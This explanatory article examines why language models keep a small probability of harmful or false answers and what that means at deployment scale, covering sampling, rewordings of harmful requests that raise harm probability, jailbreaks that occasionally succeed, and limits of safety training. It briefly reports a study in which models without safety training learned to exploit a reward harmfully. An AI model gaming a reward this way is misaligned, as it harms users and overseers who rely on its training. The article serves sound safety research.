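# Residual probability of harmful answers in language models, and what it means at deployment scale

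## What is the probability of an unwanted answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A chatbot builds its answer by repeatedly running the model, picking a next piece and adding it to the text. Almost any answer can result, including false and dangerous ones. Developers train their models to make bad answers rare, and on most questions they succeed. The residual probability of harmful answers is the small remaining chance that a model that usually answers safely will produce a dangerous falsehood, or instructions it would normally refuse to give.

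A small chance of a harmful answer is easy to miss in testing. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a post summarising the AI company's research on the problem, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with the billions of prompts (texts given to the model) that deployed models may process each day. Understanding what this chance measures and how small it is requires looking at how a model produces an answer.

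### Tokens, logits and softmax

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary typically holds many tens of thousands of them, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. For token i with logit uᵢ,

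p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. A bad token's probability can be arbitrarily small, but it is exactly zero only if the token's logit is minus infinity or the probability is too small for the computer to store.

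Training determines the logits, usually in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of training on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more probable. Developers use this stage partly to teach models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. All three stages change the probabilities of tokens, but none changes the softmax function that converts logits into probabilities.

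### Drawing a token

The software then uses these probabilities to choose a token. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, "all" in the textbook case. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same model and prompt give the same answer. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about 8 times in 100.

Temperature sampling lies between these two rules. The software divides every logit by the temperature, T, before applying softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most probable token, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal; at T = 100 all four tokens have a probability of about 0.25. The table gives the textbook case at three temperatures, with the smallest values worked out in full.

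| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.000016 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00000004 |

Jurafsky and Martin print the last two entries at T = 0.1 as 0, which is correct to two decimal places. This rounding is harmless for most purposes, but it matters for rare harms, because even an answer with a probability of 4 in 100 million can be expected to appear given enough samples.

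The probabilities of rare tokens also add up. Suppose that at each point in an answer, 40,000 tokens would be out of place, each with a probability of one in ten million. Their combined probability is 0.4%, so an answer of 500 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. Most of these tokens do no harm beyond adding an odd word, but they are why Jurafsky and Martin describe plain random sampling as too random. They call greedy decoding, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text, too boring.

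Large commercial services sample answers at random, and several no longer let developers change this. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. As of July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature setting, and later Gemini models are to reject requests that contain it. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that the model accepts only a temperature of 1. Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects any value other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software package for calling many companies' models. Developers using these models therefore cannot get rid of unlikely answers by requesting greedy decoding.

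Many safety tests have nonetheless used greedy decoding. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sampled 1,024 answers to a single prompt from a set of harmful requests and compared the share of toxic answers with the result of greedy decoding. Sampling showed significantly more toxicity on average for every model they tried. This is because greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, so it can only show harm as absent or present. If 5% of the sampled answers to a prompt are harmful, the greedy answer will usually be harmless, and the test will record no harm.

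### From one token to a whole answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, where each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens already drawn. For an answer x made of three tokens to a prompt c,

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂)

Suppose someone asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they are not. One harmful answer is "Perfectly safe", which consists of the token "Perfectly", the token "safe" and a marker that ends the answer. In this made-up example, the model gives "Perfectly" a probability of 0.001 as the first token. It gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 after "Perfectly", and the end marker a probability of 0.5 after "Perfectly safe". The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.001 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

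Nearly all of the answer's improbability comes from its first token. Assuming that every token was as unlikely as the first would give 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of 300,000. Real models show the same pattern, in which sampling one unlikely token can make the rest of a bad answer much more likely. *Leak@k* (2025) examines models trained to forget particular information. In one case, the sensitive answer began with the digit "1", and once sampling had produced that digit, the model's probabilities for the next sensitive tokens, "3" and "years", rose significantly.

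### The harm probability of a prompt

Usually nobody cares whether a model produces one exact string. What matters is whether the answer is harmful, in whatever words. That requires a judge: a classifier, a second model or a person who reads the answer and decides. Write h(x; c) = 1 if the judge calls answer x to prompt c harmful, and 0 if not. The harm probability of the prompt is then

H(c) = Σₓ p(x | c) × h(x; c)

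where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words, it is the chance that one sampled answer to this prompt is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this quantity query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the same thing for any behaviour, harmful or not, and call it the elicitation probability.

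This sum can be far larger than any of its terms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the underlying effect for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. Different strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", split a fixed amount of probability, so the probability of either string understates the probability of the meaning. The gap is small with two synonyms, but it grows very fast with the length of the answer. Suppose a harmful answer begins with a token of probability 0.001 and continues for 40 more tokens. If the model is evenly split at each of those 40 places between two words that would do equally well, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, harmful answers. Each has a probability of roughly 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the probability of getting one of them is 0.001.

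Real text is less regular, but long answers behave roughly like this, whether harmful or harmless. We can therefore infer little about how often a model does harm from the probability of one particular harmful sentence alone. Jones and colleagues faced this problem in their own experiments. In most of them, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing dangerous chemical or biological information, because they could compute it in a single run of the model. They noted that swapping two ingredients in such a sentence gives another that is just as informative, and that a test for the first wording misses the second. To better estimate how often the model does harm, they had to sample many answers and count the harmful ones, which takes a lot of computation when harm is rare.

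H(c) depends on the temperature and the judge as well as the model. In their tests on harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given harm probabilities at least as high for the same answers. Two published figures are therefore comparable only if the judge and the sampling settings match.

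### Where rare harm comes from

A harmful answer can reach a user by an unlucky draw, through a rare prompt, or because of a systematic fault.

An unlucky draw is a rare harmful answer to a prompt that the model nearly always handles well. The question about medicines is an example if "Perfectly safe" is the only harmful answer, because a user would have to ask it over 3,000 times, on average, to see that answer once. The rare answers to a single prompt are called the output tail. Jones and colleagues found many prompts whose probability of a harmful answer was below 1% but not zero. Some were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks seemed to have failed because most samples were refusals, but a few samples contained useful instructions.

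Some harmful answers are rare because the prompts that make them likely are rare. These prompts make up the input tail. Wu and Hilton (2024) isolated this source of risk in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They ran three small models, of one, two and four layers, with greedy decoding, so that each input led to exactly one next token. They then measured how often random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words, produced a chosen token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and needed about 4.3 billion random inputs per setting to establish the true values. The follow-up *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same setting and range. The chosen tokens were not harmful in themselves, but they stand in for any output that a model gives only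 on very unusual inputs. Wu and Hilton were concerned with what happens when the inputs change, because a prompt that is one in a billion among ordinary users may be common among people who are looking for it.

A systematic fault appears on ordinary prompts, in every or nearly every draw. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a model that has seen many sentences like "The professor said that he" and so learns to associate professors only with men. Such faults can do a lot of damage, but they are common enough that a small test for them will find them. Residual probability concerns the other two sources, the unlucky draw and the rare prompt, and how they combine.

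They combine by a weighted average. If D(c) is the share of traffic that consists of prompt c, the overall rate of harmful answers is

R = Σ_c D(c) × H(c)

Very different models can have the same R. One model might have a one-in-a-million probability of giving a harmful answer on every prompt, while another always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million and never to the rest. Both average one harmful answer per million prompts. Greedy decoding would make the first model safe, provided that the most probable token is always a harmless one, but it would not help the second. Repeating a prompt that has just produced a harmful answer would almost certainly get a harmless answer from the first model and the same harm again from the second. Only the second model's R would rise if the prompts that trigger harm became more common, which could happen if someone found one and shared it.

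Actual models lie somewhere between these extremes, and a slight rewording can turn an ordinary prompt into a rare one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without any attempt to trick the model under test. For one request, which asked how best to spread a certain prejudice, they estimated that Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, would give a harmful answer with a probability of about 9 in 10 million. For the worst of the 25 rewrites, which meant much the same, the estimate was 0.19. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be somewhat too high, but when the researchers sampled answers to the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful ones did appear sooner.

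Suppose one in 100,000 people with this question uses the bad wording and the rest use the original. The bad wording then contributes 0.19 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1.9 in a million, to the overall rate, and the original contributes about 0.9 in a million. The bad wording would account for about two thirds of the harmful answers, and even a thorough test of the original wording would miss them. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest harm probabilities, but that the chance of at least one harmful answer over a large set of prompts can also be high when no single prompt in it has a high harm probability.

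## Why does next-token training leave probability on bad text?

In pretraining, a model's loss at each position in a real text is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The average of these losses is the cross-entropy. The other tokens affect it only by taking up probability that could have gone to the token that came next, so a small probability on a bad token adds almost nothing to the loss.

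### The cost of a small leftover

Take a single context, and let d(x) be the share of cases in which token x comes next in the kind of text the model learns from. Let p(x) be the model's probability for the same token. The average loss in that context is

L = −Σₓ d(x) ln p(x) = Σₓ d(x) ln[d(x) / p(x)] − Σₓ d(x) ln d(x)

The first sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The remaining term is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is and does not depend on the model. Minimising cross-entropy therefore means minimising this KL divergence. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) splits the loss in the same way.

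The KL divergence penalizes a model only slightly for giving a little probability to tokens that never occur, but can penalize it heavily for giving too little to tokens that do. Suppose the model spreads a total probability of ε over tokens that never occur in a given context, and keeps the right proportions among the rest. Each token that does occur then has probability (1 − ε) d(x), where d(x) is its true probability, and the divergence is −ln(1 − ε), which is almost exactly ε when ε is small. If ε is 10⁻⁶ at every token, the extra loss is one millionth per token. A large model's loss on web text is very roughly 2 per token, so this is about one part in two million of the total. Yet a 500-token answer would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing at least one of these tokens.

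Now suppose that a token does occur, once in a million times, but the model gives it a probability of only 10⁻¹². The extra loss is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, 13 times as much as in the first case. It grows as the model's probability shrinks, and is infinite at zero. The loss from ruling out a token that does occur can therefore be far larger than the small loss from leaving some probability on tokens that don't.

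Statisticians call this direction of the KL divergence mass-covering, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Swapping the two distributions reverses the penalties, so the model is penalized most for putting probability on text outside the data. *MixCE* (2023) proposes training on a weighted mix of the two directions, in which the reverse one keeps the model from becoming broader than the data. But the reverse direction requires the true probability of each sentence the model produces, which nobody knows, so developers would have to approximate it.

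*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) argues that language is too complex for a model to work out exactly which tokens never occur, so the model does better by placing some probability on unexpected words in every context. Developers often pass over the training data only once, so each step tests the model on text it has not seen. Generalisation also spreads probability, so a model that has seen "house" in some context will give "home" some probability there too. This is mostly useful because it lets a model write new sentences. The spread of probability to unlikely words is also why some systems cut off the least likely tokens when they generate text.

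### Why further training removes it slowly

Training does push down the logit of a token that never occurs, but the push weakens as the token becomes rarer. If the token that came next is y, the loss is

−ln p(y) = −u_y + ln Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Differentiating the loss with respect to the logit of some other token k gives exp(u_k) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), which is p(k). The gradient on an unwanted token's logit therefore equals that token's probability. At a probability of one in ten the gradient is 0.1, and at one in a million it is 100,000 times smaller.

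An idealised model with only two possible tokens, one good and one bad, shows how much this slows training down. Suppose the good token always comes next in the data. Let q be the bad token's probability and z the gap between the two logits, so that q = 1 / (1 + eᶻ). Gradient descent raises the good logit at rate q and lowers the bad one at rate q, so the gap grows at rate 2q. Here one unit of time is one unit of learning rate multiplied by steps. Since q falls by q(1 − q) for each unit added to the gap,

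dq/dt = −2q²(1 − q) ≈ −2q²

and the solution for small q is

1/q(t) ≈ 1/q(0) + 2t, so that eventually q(t) ≈ 1/(2t)

The bad token's probability falls only in inverse proportion to training time. It takes about 500 units of time to reach one in a thousand, 500,000 to reach one in a million, and 500 million to reach one in a billion. At those three points, the gap between the logits is only 6.9, 13.8, and 20.7. A probability of exactly zero would need an infinite gap, which no finite amount of training produces.

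In real training, contexts share the same weights, so what a model learns from other sentences can lower a bad token's probability much faster than the token's own gradient would, or can raise it. Common optimisers also rescale gradients, and developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end. The 1/(2t) rule is therefore a poor forecast for any particular model. But the loss itself makes the gradient weaken as a bad token's probability falls, so this happens in any model trained this way.

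### Bad text that the model predicts correctly

Bad tokens often occur in the training data. If token k comes next with frequency d(k) and the model gives it probability p(k), the average gradient on its logit is p(k) − d(k). Training therefore lowers the token's probability when it is above d(k) and raises it when it is below. The probability settles at d(k), and more training will not bring it to zero.

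Web text contains false health advice, abuse and instructions for doing harm, and a perfect predictor would reproduce all of it at the rate at which it occurs. Part of the leftover probability of a bad answer therefore matches the data, and the excess is error. In the made-up example of the two medicines, the model gave the answer "Perfectly safe" a probability of 0.0003. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 answers to that question in the training text are the same. Then 0.0002 of the probability matches the data and 0.0001 is error. A better predictor would remove only the error. Lowering the probability further, to one in a million, would increase the loss on that question by about 0.0009.

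*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in the training data among the causes of false answers, under the phrase "garbage in, garbage out", and cites several studies in which models repeated such errors. For a given prompt, it is usually impossible to measure how much of the probability on bad text faithfully reflects the data, because most prompts never appear in the data word for word and so have no frequency to compare with. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because more data and better models reduce the erroneous part, while the faithful part remains unless developers filter the data or train the model for something other than prediction.

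### False statements from true data

A language model can produce falsehoods even if its training data contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that predicts well, in the sense of being calibrated, must make up (hallucinate) some facts. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published. Sums and inequalities are systematic, meaning that a model can learn the rule behind them, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors there.

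The argument starts from facts that appear only once. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. The Good–Turing estimate, from Alan Turing's work, is that the next such statement has a 200 in 1,000, or 20%, chance of giving a person's birthday that is not in the set. One way to see why is to hide one statement at random. There is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't contain the same person's birthday, because this happens only when the hidden statement is one of the 200.

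The second ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability occur, on average, with that probability in real text. If 20% of real statements about birthdays concern birthdays missing from the training set, then roughly 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates must also concern missing birthdays. The model can't tell which of these statements are true, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of them will be false.

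Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The proof assumes that the world does not change, that each document contains at most one fact, that all the training data is true, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The first four assumptions mostly make the model's task easier than it is in practice. The last two matter more. With only 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is empty. It works for richer statements, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why.

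Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later found a more general argument that also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". They turned the language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. If there are |E| plausible errors, the classifier accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The test for it is half valid text and half errors picked at random. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces every error that the classifier accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The classifier's other mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. A calibrated model must generate statements below the threshold as often as they occur in real text, yet the |V| valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so errors make up the rest. Together these give

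error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often the model and real text produce statements above the threshold. No classifier can do better than chance on birthdays that the training data lacks. If these make up 20% of cases, they add 10% to the misclassification rate and about 20% to the error rate. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the version of the bound for arbitrary facts gives a floor of about 19%, minus δ.

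Pretraining tends to make δ small. If we multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescale the total to 1, the slope of the loss is the model's share of statements above the threshold minus the data's share, the same difference that appeared in the gradient on a single logit. If this difference isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model close to a minimum should have a δ close to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reprint OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less calibrated after reinforcement learning. That test is only a rough stand-in for the calibration of free text.

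*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, updates the argument. Its supplement describes a calibrated model that nearly reaches the floor. The model memorises every birthday in its training data and chooses uniformly among the 365 dates for everyone else. Its error rate is about 364/365 of the share of facts seen once. Almost every answer about the people whose birthdays it hasn't memorised is wrong, but each wrong date has a probability of less than 0.3%, so someone checking for one particular wrong date would rarely see it.

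### Are such errors inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala point out that any model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes hallucinate, and that the rate is what matters. Some researchers have argued from the theory of computation that hallucination is inevitable because no computable model can answer every possible question correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that errors on an infinite set of inputs can still have a negligible total probability, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that such data exists. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections that follow a power law, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows.

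A model can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe that a system never hallucinates if it looks up answers in a database and returns "I don't know" for every other question. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post for general readers, makes the same point. This conclusion is consistent with the theorem, because a model that abstains this way is no longer calibrated to its training text.

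However, abstaining also loses correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 25% of questions wrongly. Cutting the errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers, because the model's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The *Nature* paper reports a milder trade-off in real models. The researchers had each model answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. The version that abstains would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, and Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for hallucinations that persist after later training.

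Another way to lower the floor is to make the model miscalibrated on purpose. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) used simulations where the true facts were known and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and halved its hallucinations in some cases. Miscalibration makes a lower rate possible but does not guarantee it. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of simulation to study training that adds noise to protect data privacy, and found that the resulting miscalibration increased hallucinations.

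Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that Kalai and Vempala's argument does not require the model to be calibrated. They kept the assumptions that facts are sparse and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and considered any model that puts some probability on statements outside its training data. If the model spreads this probability widely, most of it lands on falsehoods because most unseen statements are false. If it concentrates the probability on a few statements, those are almost certainly false, since it had no basis for choosing them. If at most one in a million unseen statements could be true, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability the model puts on unseen statements falls on false ones. Unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, this result does not weaken as the training set grows.

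The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. But large language models constantly write new sentences that are true, by restating something they have seen or applying a rule. Das and Srivastava tested a looser case with very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that the share of new text closely tracked the share that judges rejected. However, the judges were deciding whether a text could pass as a review, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from limited memory in a closed world, without relying on unseen facts. Limited memory may help explain invented book and article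 references, which are common even though most real references appear many times in training data.

These theorems apply to some harmful answers much better than to others. A model may say two medicines are safe to take together because its training text contains that mistake, or because the interaction appears there so rarely that the model is effectively guessing. Working instructions for causing harm rarely come from guessing, because almost all guesses would fail. A model can produce them because its training data contained similar instructions or because it has learned the science behind them, and in both cases better prediction makes the instructions more accurate.

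## Why does safety training shrink that probability without removing it?

Safety training changes the goal from predicting text to giving good answers, but it starts from the probabilities the model learned in pretraining. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on refusals, then use reinforcement learning or train on pairs of better and worse answers. Any of these methods can make a harmful answer much rarer, but none reduces its probability to zero.

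### Supervised training on refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. As a harmful opening such as "Sure" becomes less likely, the push against it therefore weakens, just as it does in pretraining. Fine-tuning is also usually far shorter than pretraining.

Once harmful openings are rare, other errors add more to the loss. A probability of one in 10,000 on "Sure" adds only 0.0001 to the loss on each refusal. If half the refusals in the data use one stock phrase and half use another, but the model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%, that error adds about 0.02, or 200 times as much. Most of the remaining training signal therefore concerns the wording of refusals.

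### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives each whole answer y a score r(y). The function is often a second model that developers have trained on human judgements. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that maximising the average score alone drives a model towards a few top-scoring answers, at the expense of fluency and variety. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the model in training, and λ for the weight of the penalty. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

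J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − λ Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one. Korbak and colleagues write its weight as β, while *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses 1/β.

The best possible π has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

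where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y) / π*(y)]

The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π to π*, so J is highest when the two are equal. Dymetman (2026) gives a version of this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and points out that π* assigns a positive probability to every answer that had one at the start. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the result also holds when the reward comes from an automatic correctness check.

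Now suppose that every harmful answer scores Δ less than every harmless one. Dividing π* for the harmful answers by π* for the harmless ones gives

odds of harm after training = odds of harm before training × exp(−Δ/λ)

For a prompt with a starting harm probability of 10⁻², a reward gap of 5 and a penalty weight of 1, the odds of a harmful answer start at 1 to 99. Perfect training would multiply those odds by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, which would reduce the harm probability to about 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 14,700. A million such prompts would still produce about 68 harmful answers.

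The result depends heavily on λ. The table keeps the same starting probability and reward gap.

| Penalty weight λ | Factor exp(−5/λ) | Harm probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.082 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1 | 0.0067 | 1 in 14,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.2 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 in 7 trillion |

Zhao and colleagues used penalty weights of 0.2 and 2 for two small models, which they described as relatively high. With a low enough weight, the optimal model would assign practically no probability to harmful answers, so the penalty alone can't explain harmful answers from a model trained that way.

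The harm probability also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimum for the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one. For the example with λ = 1, its formula gives a harm probability of about 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 14,700. This direction is mass-covering, so it penalizes making the starting model's harmful answers very rare.

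Errors in the reward can matter more than the penalty. Suppose the reward model scores some harmful answers as harmless, and these make up 1% of the starting probability of a harmful answer. Their combined probability stays at about 1 in 10,000 however small λ is. In the example with λ = 1, they account for more than half of the remaining probability of harm.

Lowering λ can also make a model's answers less varied. As λ approaches zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which never gives a bad answer and keeps the good ones in their original proportions. A real model may be unable to represent that distribution. Dymetman tested this with a tiny model that chose each token by looking only at the one before it, and rewarded three-token sequences whose first and last tokens matched. Nine sequences qualified, but at λ = 0.1 the model put 97% of its probability on one of them.

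Some developers drop the penalty. The best possible model then gives zero probability to any answer that scores below the maximum. But a model with finite logits can't reach zero, and it can get close only if training keeps pushing harmful answers down.

### Answers that training never samples

Reinforcement learning for language models is usually on-policy, which means that the model learns from answers it has just produced. Zhao and colleagues point out that such training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only if the model samples it. For an answer with probability 10⁻⁸, the chance of never appearing in ten million samples is

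(1 − 10⁻⁸)^10,000,000 ≈ exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

There is thus a 90% chance that training never directly penalises this answer, however low its reward would be.

Even a much more common harmful answer produces little training signal. Many training methods draw several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the average of the others. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 1,000, a group of eight has a 99.2% chance of containing none. The comparison then produces no update if all eight are refusals with the same reward. If the rewards differ, the update reflects differences among harmless answers, such as their style.

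Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the spread of rewards among the model's answers shrinks, whether those rewards are high or low. They focused mainly on models stuck on bad answers, but the theorem applies equally to a model that almost always refuses. Optimisers that rescale gradients don't solve the problem, because they rescale a whole batch of prompts together, so a prompt with almost no spread in rewards still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

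Zhao and colleagues observed the slowdown in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on one prompt with answers of at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the exact probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first, but not much further as training continued. A method called RePULSe, which deliberately samples bad answers, reached a much lower probability. Its average reward was nearly the same, so that measure barely reflected the difference in the probability of bad answers.

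Training can still lower the probability of answers it never samples. Raising the probability of good answers leaves less for all other answers, though this effect is tiny once the good answers have nearly all the probability. Generalisation can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model has 100,000 different harmful answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and all of them begin with "Sure". Their combined probability is 1 in 1,000, so ten million samples would include about 10,000 harmful answers if that rate stayed the same. Penalising each sampled harmful answer can lower the probability of "Sure" as a first token. If training makes "Sure" 1,000 times rarer and changes nothing after it, all 100,000 answers become 1,000 times rarer, including those never sampled.

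Generalisation fails when a rare harmful answer has little in common with the answers that training penalises, or a lot in common with answers that it rewards. For example, "perfectly safe" is the correct answer about many pairs of medicines, and rewarding it for those could make it more likely for a pair that is dangerous to combine. Generalisation may also fail when the prompt is unlike those in training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training mainly makes existing refusal patterns more likely, leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place, and is unlikely to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

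On-policy training can reinforce a behaviour only if the model produces it. This can protect a model when a faulty reward favours harmful behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared models with and without prior safety training in a setting where harmful behaviour could earn reward. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training learned to exploit the reward harmfully, while chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. The effect varied with the design of the training environment, so it is not a dependable safeguard.

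### Preference training without sampling

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids some of this blindness by training on a fixed set of answer pairs. Each pair has a preferred answer y⁺, such as a refusal, and a rejected answer y⁻, such as compliance with a harmful request. DPO measures how far training has shifted the balance between them:

M = ln[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − ln[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

and minimises ln(1 + exp(−λM)). Its designers derived it from the KL-penalised objective, so λ plays the same role as before.

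DPO directly pushes down the probability of a rejected answer, even if the model would produce it only once in 100 million samples. Because the loss uses the logarithm of that probability, the push doesn't weaken as the answer becomes rare, only as M grows. DPO can therefore make a known harmful answer very rare, but only if the data includes that answer or one similar enough for the model to generalise from.

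Losses of this kind also constrain only how likely the two answers are relative to each other, without fixing the probability of either, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Suppose training lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of a rejected answer from 0.01 to 0.0001. The loss improves because the ratio between them rises from 60 to 3,000, but the combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.39 to about 0.70, and some of those may be harmful.

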